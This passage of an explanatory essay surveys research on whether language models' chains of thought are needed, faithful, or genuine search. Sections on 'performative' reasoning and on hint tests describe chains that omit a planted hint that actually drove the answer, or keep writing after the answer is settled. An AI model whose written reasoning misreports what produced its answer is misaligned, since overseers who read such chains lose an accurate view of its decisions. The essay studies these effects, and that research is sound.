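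The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a step is to change the step and measure the effect on the model's answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with eleven open models in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, the source of the 30% to 60% figure in Quanta Magazine. They slightly altered the numbers in one step of a chain that a model had written, added the words "The final result is" straight after that step, and compared how probable the model's original answer was with and without the alteration.

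They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. Suppose the model has already worked out the answer and then checks it. Altering the check may make no difference while the earlier steps are intact, leaving the answer's probability at 90%. But if the earlier steps are damaged, a correct check might raise the probability from 20% to 60%. The score would then be

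(0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps and steps that mattered were mixed together in the same chains.

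Some of the decorative steps were checks. In some cases, the earlier steps contained errors and the model's check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. The researchers adjusted the model's internal state in these cases along a direction that separated used steps from unused ones in other chains. This made the model follow its check and correct the answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

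The percentages probably overstate how much of a chain is useless, because the method makes the model answer immediately after each step. On the 24 puzzle, 10 − 4 = 6 is essential, but a model stopped there might fail to give the answer whether or not the 6 was correct, and the step would then score close to zero. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with the method undervaluing steps that later ones build on.

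A second experiment partly answers this objection. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps all at once, and the model still answered most of the problems correctly from what was left. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly. The experiment shows only that the model could get the answer from the remaining text. Whoever wrote 6 × 4 = 24 needed the earlier step that produced the 6, but a reader can get the 24 without it.

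The best evidence that models can do without some of the text in their chains comes from further training. After the researchers trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened chains, its average chain on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The model had therefore been writing at least 50% more text than it needed on those problems. On GSM8K, its chains also got shorter, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

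### Solving a maze with notes on another maze

Deleting steps tests whether a model needs a particular piece of text, while Kambhampati's group tested whether the text has to make sense. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model had to write a log of a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes.

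A* keeps a list of squares it could examine next. It scores each square as the number of moves from the start plus the number that would remain to the goal if there were no walls, and it examines the square with the lowest score. A square that is 5 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The log records each square when A* adds it to the list and again when A* examines it. The format is strict enough that a program can check whether every line is a legal step of A* on that maze, which nobody can do for the pages of English that DeepSeek-R1 writes.

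The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with the correct logs, one on the same mazes with no logs, and one with the logs swapped, so that each maze was paired with the log from a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the model without logs found a valid path 10.0% of the time and the one with correct logs 79.9%. The model with swapped logs scored 83.3%, although none of its logs were valid for the maze it was solving.

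On a more open, cave-like type of maze, the gap was much larger: the model trained on correct logs scored 56.2%, and the one trained on swapped logs scored 89.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths then raised the model trained on correct logs to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid A* log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Log length was not a reliable guide to difficulty either. On mazes like those in its training data, a model wrote longer logs when A* needed more steps. On an unfamiliar type, log length had almost no relation to the number of A* steps (a correlation of 0.02), and many logs reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without a solution. A long chain from these models was therefore not good evidence that they were working harder on a harder problem, though people often read long chains that way.

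It isn't clear how the models used the irrelevant logs, which may have acted only as filler. Valmeekam and colleagues think that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the logs and recovered when they swapped all of them. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), makes the same point. Accuracy may have fallen after the partial swap because a model trained on a mixture can neither rely on the logs nor learn to ignore them. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a chain may work like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

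This is strong evidence that written steps can help without meaning what they appear to mean, but weaker evidence about large language models, which learn from text where the steps mostly fit the problem. The models in the experiment had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, although the researchers got largely similar results when they gave extra training to an 8-billion-parameter language model. The answer was also a list of moves, so even a model with a useless log wrote out its path one move at a time and could use each move to choose the next.

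The maze results also show that text describing a search is not enough to establish that a search produced the answer. A correct A* log records a full search, including the alternatives, the estimates and the choice between them. Yet a model that wrote correct logs did slightly worse than a model of the same design that wrote about the wrong maze before answering.

### What dots can and cannot replace

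A row of dots is the extreme case of meaningless text. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers could solve two artificial problems using dots in place of a chain of thought. The same networks could not solve them by answering immediately. They needed special training to use the dots, which fits with LaMDA's failure to benefit from dots in 2022. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought "has to be meaningful in any sense".

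But dots can't replace every chain, because they carry no intermediate results. If the usual conjectures about complexity are right, a fixed network could follow the cups through any number of shuffles by writing one line per shuffle, but not by writing dots, however many.

Whether a model needs to write meaningful text depends on the problem. If the model can solve the problem in one pass, it can answer whether it first writes nothing, a string of dots or a long explanation. If the problem takes more dependent steps than the network can do in one pass, the model has to put intermediate results into the text, though not necessarily in a form that people can read.

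### When the model settles on its answer

If a model can answer a question in one forward pass, it may have the answer long before its chain of thought states it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. At points along each chain, the researchers used a probe to try to predict the final answer from the model's internal state, interrupted the model and made it answer early, and had another model try to predict the final answer from the chain so far.

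On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that largely relies on recall, the probe could identify the answer far earlier than the model reading the text. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS were already confident in an answer but kept producing text that read as if it were still undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard, multi-step science questions, the reasoning looked much more genuine. Stopping generation as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

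Boppana and colleagues also found that moments of apparent insight and backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's expected answer. In these two large models, phrases that suggested a change of mind usually accompanied a real one, although the maze logs are a reason to distrust such phrases.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when models commit to an answer with when their text states it, using nine smaller open models and seven sets of problems. After each step, they estimated the probability that the model's internal state gave to the correct answer, counted the model as committed if this was above 30%, and checked whether the text had already stated the answer. Commitment and text agreed at 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they classified, the model's commitment had stopped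 changing but the model kept writing.

When they replaced this later text, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other nearby steps lowered it more. Cutting a chain off at one of these idle steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

Some of the idle text may be repetition caused by the researchers' use of greedy decoding, which often sends small reasoning models into loops. A model stuck in a loop would look like one that had settled on an answer and kept generating text. A probability of 30% is also a low threshold for calling a model committed, although thresholds from 10% to 50% gave similar results.

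ProsQA is a test that amounts to finding a route through a graph. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs got 98.3% of its questions right, but the model's text and internal state agreed at only 32.9% of steps about when it had found the answer. Across the test sets, chains tended to help most where this agreement was weakest, and ProsQA accounts for much of that pattern. The written chain was useful on ProsQA but a poor guide to when the model had found the answer, so if there was a search, the chain may not show where it happened.

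### Whether the chain is a true report

A faithful trace is a chain of thought that correctly reports the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can yet check this in full for a large model, because there is no complete account of the computation to compare the chain with. Researchers instead test for a specific omission. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and find the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. If the chain in such a case gives reasons for C without mentioning the hint, it has left out part of what produced the answer.

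Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models did. They suspect that reinforcement learning with simple rules for right and wrong answers encourages this. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts that it does. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so training doesn't favor chains that honestly report how the model got there unless those chains also work better.

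Models also differ widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the share of chains that passed a test of this type ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with R1 at 74.8%. These figures depend on the judge, which was a language model, Claude Sonnet, that decided whether each chain was faithful. When a two-stage procedure judged the chains instead, R1's score rose to 94.8% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's fell from 81.0% to 71.9%. With a range this wide across models, it makes little sense to call chains of thought in general faithful or unfaithful.

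A high score on hint tests is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a model mentions an influence the researchers planted. Such a test would not detect the two routes Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, and a chain containing only "36 + 59 = 95" describes neither of them.

### A chain as working memory

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that people expect the wrong thing of these chains. They ask you to imagine working on a problem at a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed to carry on, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking you did between words. You would need the board to solve the problem, but a visitor could easily misunderstand it.

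A language model is in a similar position. It reuses internal states from earlier passes only to save time, since it could recompute them exactly from the text.

Their main example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each one is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so that

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A program that writes the sequence one number at a time needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get 42. But the list doesn't show how the program got 42, because it leaves out the products and the sum. Another program might add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 when it reads them. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and work just as well. It would need every number in that record, even though each would be wrong if taken at face value.

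Levy and colleagues therefore treat a chain of thought as a record of a computation's state, which only has to be useful to the model in later passes. This fits the evidence better than treating the chain as an explanation, because it accounts for steps that affect the answer but leave out most of the computation, and it lets the text carry meanings other than its English ones.

Levy and colleagues go too far, though, when they say without qualification that the text is not a faithful explanation. Models learn from human writing, where 23 − 20 = 3 has its ordinary arithmetic meaning, and the simplest way for a model to use that line later is to read it the same way. When Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in steps with high scores, the models' answers changed too, which suggests that the models were using those numbers. So far there is no sign that ordinary chains are mostly written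 in a private code, although a model could use one.

### Whether it is reasoning

An inaccurate report of reasoning does not show that no reasoning took place. A juror may reason carefully to a verdict and later misremember which evidence was decisive. Duvenaud's reply to Graepel, that people make up explanations too, supports this point.

The comparison with people is limited, however, because we have many other grounds for thinking that people reason, whereas for a language model the written chain is often the main evidence. If the chain didn't help produce the answer, anyone who still says that the model reasoned has to find the reasoning in its internal computation. On a recall question from MMLU, there may be no reasoning there either, because the model may have recalled the answer and written steps it didn't need. On a graph problem like those in ProsQA, the model has to do more than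 recall, whether in the chain or in its internal computation.

Boghossian's taking condition says that a thinker must take the premises to support a conclusion and draw it for that reason. Experiments that alter steps test only whether the answer depends on them. If a model gives the same answer whatever a step says, it did not draw its conclusion from that step. If the answer changes with the step, the model relied on it, but may not have taken it as support. The depressive's gloomy thought also depends on the cheerful one before it, without being inferred from it. A single chain can contain both inferences and steps that don't affect the answer, so there is no reason to expect one verdict on the whole text.

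None of these tests measures search. A model could write 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24, use every line to reach its answer, and report exactly what it computed, without considering another first step. Newell and Simon would have called that a search with one branch. LeCun would say it was not search, and therefore not reasoning, even if the chain were perfectly faithful.

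## Backtracking within one chain of thought

A chain of thought can go back on itself, and a single line of text can then carry a search. A model solving the 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13 might write:

1. Start with 4, 9, 10, 13. Try 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13, 13.
2. 13 + 13 = 26, then 26 − 10 = 16. Not 24.
3. 13 − 10 = 3, then 3 × 13 = 39. Too big.
4. Starting with 4 + 9 isn't working. Go back to 4, 9, 10, 13.
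5. Try 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9, 13.
6. 13 − 9 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. Done.

This text contains two alternative first steps, some consequences of each, a comparison of the results with 24, and a choice based on that comparison. If the model actually reached its answer this way, it searched.

The textbook method for such a puzzle is depth-first search. It follows one line to its end, then returns to the most recent position that still has an untried step and tries it. It stores the positions on the current line and deletes each one after trying every step from there. If it started with 4 + 9 = 13, it would try all 108 continuations before trying another first step.

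Failed lines in a chain of thought stay in the context, the text that the model reads on every pass, and are its only written record of what it has tried. The model has to pick out the current position from all the old ones, which is easier if it has just restated "4, 9, 10, 13". Failed lines also keep adding computation, because the work done by attention grows with the square of the chain's length.

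No separate program decides when to return, either. The model generates the words "go back" through forward passes, like any other words. In the example, it gives up on 4 + 9 after trying 2 of the 108 continuations. This is the right decision because none of the other 106 works, but the model has not checked them. Depth-first search would have tried them all before going back.

Whether a model backtracks can also depend on things unrelated to the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines models trained on a mixture of straight solutions from DeepSeek-V3 and backtracking ones from DeepSeek-R1. Changing the first word of the response, for instance between "Let" and "To", could switch a model from one style to the other and greatly change its accuracy.

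### What textbook solutions leave out

Most published solutions contain no backtracking. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that this is why ordinary chains of thought fail on hard problems. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A finite set of points lies in a plane, with no three on a line. A line through one point turns clockwise until it hits another point, then turns about that one, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that the starting point and line can be chosen so that the line turns about every point infinitely often.

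The proof starts by choosing a line with about half the points on each side. The line keeps this split as it turns, so it must eventually coincide with the halving line through any other point. The proof takes a few sentences and no advanced mathematics, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Many tried standard tools that didn't work. The opening step looks pointless until one knows the rest of the proof, so nobody could have written it from left to right without exploring first.

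Xiang and colleagues write the process behind such a solution as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a),

where q is the question, the z's are the exploratory thoughts, the s's are the published steps and a is the answer. They call the z's the Meta Chain-of-Thought. A model that learns from published solutions sees only q, the s's and a. It has to learn to produce s₁ straight from q, and that one step may hide any amount of computation.

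This is convincing for olympiad proofs. It matters less for school algebra, where, as Xiang and colleagues accept, the textbook steps are roughly the steps a person takes to find the answer. It suggests that training models on the exploration as well would help.

### Training on traces with mistakes

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues had already tried this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) with Countdown, a version of the 24 puzzle in which the target varies. One of their problems is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. One of the search traces instead lists 30 intermediate positions, moving between them by name, before reaching a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

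The researchers wrote 12 simple search programs, ran them on 500,000 problems and saved everything the programs tried as text. Only about 57% of these traces reached the target. The researchers then trained a 250-million-parameter network on the traces, and an identical network on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems. The network trained on traces had seen far fewer correct answers, but it solved 51.27% of new problems, while the network trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%.

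The maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues are a reason for caution here, since a small network did just as well with a log from the wrong maze. But those networks wrote the log before the path, so the path might not have depended on the log. In Countdown, the solution is part of the search text, and the search stops when it reaches the solution. If the network had already computed the answer before writing the failed attempts, the network trained to write the answer immediately should have done about as well, but it solved only half as many problems.

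After further training that rewarded correct solutions, the network solved about 36% of a sample of problems on which the original traces had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the 12 programs could solve. Researchers have since added explicit backtracking commands to models and turned records of more sophisticated searches into training text, according to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026).

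### Backtracking that nobody demonstrated

R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning to go back over its reasoning steps, without being shown examples of this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that ten words suggesting reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

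These counts are weak evidence of search because the responses were getting longer, and longer responses contain more of most words. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of a response at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the late rise of "wait". In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, reaches an equation in x⁴, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and goes back to the original equation. In the part that DeepSeek printed, it then repeats the same first step, squaring both sides.

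Some models improve less with this training than DeepSeek's did. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

The researchers found that, before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama, which is a likely cause of the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that already appears in some successful responses. Size alone didn't produce the habit, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also rarely backtracked.

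To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of backtracking and checking that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it was learning to backtrack and check rather than learning the solutions. Training on examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left its score at 30% to 35%, so the extra length did not explain the improvement.

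Llama also caught up after further training on mathematical web pages that the researchers selected for these habits. The web therefore contains more exploratory working, in places where people think aloud, than the claim about textbooks might suggest. Ordinary training may still not include enough of it.

Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing comments on its attempts, such as that 280 was too high. It tried one combination after another and stopped at the right one. It presumably now judged each combination within the forward pass, so a reader could see the alternatives but no longer the reasons for rejecting them. Models that reason without any text can also change their answers. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), one such model settled on an answer for several steps and then moved to another in 32% of cases.

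### Two puzzles, two results

The Stream of Search comparison is flawed because the searching network used far more computation. A long trace can try dozens of combinations, while a clean solution is a single try. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small networks either on the traces of a depth-first search or on correct solutions alone. At test time, the networks trained on solutions could make separate attempts until they had used as much computation as the backtracking networks, and they succeeded if any attempt was right.

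On Countdown, the separate attempts won. On hard sudokus, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, backtracking won.

Part of the explanation is the depth of the problems, because backtracking helps most when there is a lot of correct work to keep. Suppose each choice is right half the time and a wrong choice is obvious immediately. Starting over after every mistake takes 8 attempts on average to get three choices in a row right, and 1,024 to get ten. Going back only one step takes about 6 guesses for three choices and 20 for ten. Countdown with four numbers takes three steps, while a hard sudoku has about 60 empty cells.

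The quality of the training traces mattered too. The depth-first search that generated the Countdown traces had solved only 57% of the problems, and the network learned to reproduce its inefficient steps as well as its successful ones. Increasing the network's size to as much as 144 million parameters did not help. On sudoku, where the search used to generate the traces solved nearly every puzzle, larger networks did better. The Countdown traces also included more detail than the network needed. When Qin and colleagues left out one intermediate step, the network did about as well as the separate attempts, presumably because it could do that step within a forward pass.

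After reinforcement learning, the backtracking network for Countdown solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and it no longer made the same pattern of mistakes as that program. If the network had only been reproducing the look of a search, it would have had no obvious way to outperform the program.

These networks are tiny, and answers to both puzzles are easy to check, which suits the method of making many attempts. The results are better evidence about when backtracking helps than about how well large reasoning models do it.

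### Search trees from 9,696 chains of thought

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), has the most detailed measurements of how large models search. They used the four-in-a-row game from van Opheusden's study of people. They held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 models whose reasoning they could read in full. Those 14 included DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6, several Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

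Another model, GPT-5, turned each chain into a tree. If a player considered two moves and imagined two replies to one of them, the tree had two branches, one of which split again. To check GPT-5's trees, the researchers drew 140 of them by hand. GPT-5's tree matched exactly in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by a single move.

Models that built bigger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also built bigger trees and won more when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. Nothing else about the model had changed, so this is good evidence that the extra deliberation helped.

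But the trees were shallow. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, and the averages for individual models ran from 1.0 to 3.5. Van Opheusden's estimates for people were between 4 and 6, though the comparison is rough because those estimates had to be inferred from people's moves. Considering more first moves was associated with winning more often. Looking further ahead made no detectable difference once the number of first moves was taken into account.

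Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees. Suppose move A looks better than move B, but the opponent has a strong reply to A and none to B. A myopic player, who judges each move only by the position it immediately produces, picks A, while a player who uses the whole tree picks B. The researchers fitted both rules to each model's choices, and the myopic rule predicted them better for every model. Where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule predicted the model's move on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. Van Opheusden had found that the full-tree rule was the better predictor of people's choices.

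The myopic rule counts the opponent's unfinished rows, so it can detect a threat without looking ahead to the move that carries it out. The result depends slightly on how positions are scored. With a more general scoring method, deeper positions still got no weight for 10 of the 13 models in this analysis, but they got some for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for GPT-OSS-120B at both settings.

An experiment on three of the models tested the same point directly. The researchers deleted parts of a finished chain and made the model choose again:

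| What the model could still read | Turns on which its move changed |
|---|---|
| Everything except the final decision | 0–2% |
| The same, without any discussion of the chosen move | 32–60% |
| The same, with the immediate case for the chosen move put back | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, with the deeper analysis of that move put back too | 2–4% |

The discussion of a move therefore affected the choice, and nearly all of the effect came from the part about the move's immediate merits. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move almost never changed anything.

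The models wrote out lookahead that they barely used. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring it may sometimes be sensible for a model that often misjudges positions several moves away. The unused lookahead could also be left over from training, since rewarding only final answers doesn't discourage useless analysis.

The models still compared alternatives. They listed several moves, judged the position after each one and chose on that basis. This is greedy search one move deep, which is a poor way to play a strategic game, though human beginners tend to play this way too.

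### Wandering, and giving up too soon

A systematic search would do better. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a search as systematic if it meets three criteria. Every step must follow the rules of the problem (validity), the search must reach at least one solution (effectiveness), and every position it visits must be needed either to reach a solution or to rule out a dead end (necessity).

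They tested six reasoning models, from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and found violations of all three criteria. On a 24 puzzle with 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. When asked to list every distinct ordering of some items, all six models missed a growing share as the number of orderings rose, though the decline came later for the larger models.

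Lu and colleagues also explain why such faults can go unnoticed. Suppose a problem has d levels of choices and m solutions, and at each fork the model has a probability q of not overlooking the branch it needs. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the model succeeds almost every time at 10 levels, 57% of the time at 50 and 6% at 100, so a test made up of short problems would not show how often it fails on long ones.

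The criteria are too strict to define search, though Lu and colleagues did not quite intend them as a definition. De Groot's grandmasters returned to the same moves repeatedly, so they would probably fail the necessity criterion. A program that tries every sequence of operations on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 1 has searched, but it fails the effectiveness criterion because those numbers cannot make 24.

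Another fault is dropping a good line of reasoning too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Wrong answers contained about five times as many changes of approach as right ones, and more than three times as many tokens. In one case, the model reached a workable idea within 411 tokens, moved on, tried 24 others and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that hasty switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers.

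Difficulty could explain much of this, because a hard problem makes any solver more likely to change approach and to fail. Wang and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct line of thought. That figure is probably too high, because the models used to judge the lines accepted about 18% of the incorrect ones in a check. If those errors are independent, an answer with ten incorrect lines and no correct one has an 87% chance of being counted as containing a correct one.

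The better evidence comes from an experiment that made words such as "alternatively" less probable for a while after each new idea. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose without any retraining, so on those problems, at least, the model had been switching between ideas too readily.

However, switching is often right. Suppose one approach works 80% of the time and another 20%, and a model picks the better one 60% of the time. If its attempt fails, there is a 73% chance that it picked the worse approach. Switching then succeeds 64% of the time, and repeating the same approach only 36%. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) proves more generally that going back can help even a model that already tends to choose well. Models do not reliably judge when to stop an attempt, and they also make the opposite mistake of continuing too long. *TopoBench* (2026) has a category for chains that start with a wrong move and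 keep building on it.

All the large models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the measurements may well understate what current ones can do. Outsiders can't easily check this when makers release only summaries of their models' chains. For that reason, Chen and colleagues had no trees to analyse for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, although both played in the four-in-a-row tournament.

### Poor search and no search

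Premise 3 is that a language model generating text does not search. Someone who looks one move ahead, forgets what they have tried and gives up at the wrong moment is still searching, though badly. The studies of large reasoning models mostly describe faults like these, and some of those faults, such as revisiting a position or abandoning a line of reasoning too early, are possible only for something that explores alternatives.

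A defender of the premise could reply that real search has to be systematic, or has to look several moves ahead. Premise 2 would then mean that nobody reasons without searching systematically or deeply. By that standard, beginners at four in a row would not count as reasoning, and most grandmasters wouldn't either if search had to be systematic.

The more serious reply is that the text only resembles a search and the answer comes from elsewhere. This is clearly true of some chains, such as those in four in a row where the model didn't use the lookahead it wrote, but it is hard to believe that it is true of all of them. Deleting the discussion of a move changed the model's choice on up to 60% of turns, and the small Countdown networks, in their written searches, found solutions that the programs they had learned from could not.

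Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim about language models, but it can still be true of a particular answer, such as a solution that the model writes without backtracking.

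## Many attempts and sub-agents in parallel

Even a model that never backtracks can be part of a search, because a program can run it many times on the same question and keep the best answer. In the simplest version, the attempts run independently, each starting from only the question.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

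1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Researchers call the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts its pass@k.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that averages 2% on a test might have a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, and 100 attempts at each problem would then solve only 49% of the test.

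A user also doesn't have an 87% chance of ending up with the right answer, because only about two of the 100 answers are right and the user needs some way to tell which. With a way to choose, the whole procedure fits the definition of search, with complete answers as the alternatives.

### Choosing among the answers

Majority voting needs no checker. The program returns the most common final answer, which works well when the right answers agree and the mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote over 100 attempts will be right nearly 90% of the time. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and that wrong answer 40% of the time, the same vote will be right only about 10% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. With 1,000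 attempts, it will almost never be right. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers better than essays.

Another method is to score each answer, often with a second model trained to predict which answers are right, and return the one with the top score. This can find the right answer even when few attempts reach it. But scorers make mistakes, and choosing the top score tends to select wrong answers that were scored too high. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a wrong answer that outscores every right one. Ten attempts will rarely include such an answer, but 10,000 almost certainly will.

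An exact verifier, such as a proof checker, never accepts a wrong answer. It may reject some correct proofs, for instance by running out of time, but the program can generate more, so the user actually gets the 87%.

Most subjects have no exact verifier. Programmers rely on test suites, and a faulty program can pass those. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. If the program keeps trying until something passes, the result will be right with probability

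0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 67%,

however many attempts it makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out what follows for weak models. If a stronger model is right 70% of the time on its first attempt, the weaker one can never catch up by trying again.

They tested this on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests checked whether the accepted programs really worked. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

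Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to allow. Assuming a faulty program does four times as much harm as a working one does good, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they analysed this way. Easy tasks are solved in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a faulty program is more likely to pass the tests. But much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit.

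### Whether training adds reasoning or sharpens selection

Researchers can also use repeated sampling to investigate whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to produce solutions that it could already produce occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

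An example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives the same pattern by treating a model as a mixture of strategies. Training shifts weight to the strategies that earn the most reward overall, which can take weight away from a strategy that works only on a few hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves.

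The training method makes this likely. If a model answers each question 16 times and each response has a 2% chance of being correct, all 16 will be wrong 72% of the time. Every response then gets the same reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about problems with no correct response, and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this limitation.

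One objection to Yue's result is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may get the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if its steps are also correct. It reports that base models often reached right answers through flawed steps, while the trained models' steps passed even the strictest version of the check. But the checker was a language model with 8 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues had read some of the chains themselves. For the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, they found at least one sound chain for 24 out of 25, compared with 23 out of 25 for the trained model. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass all its tests.

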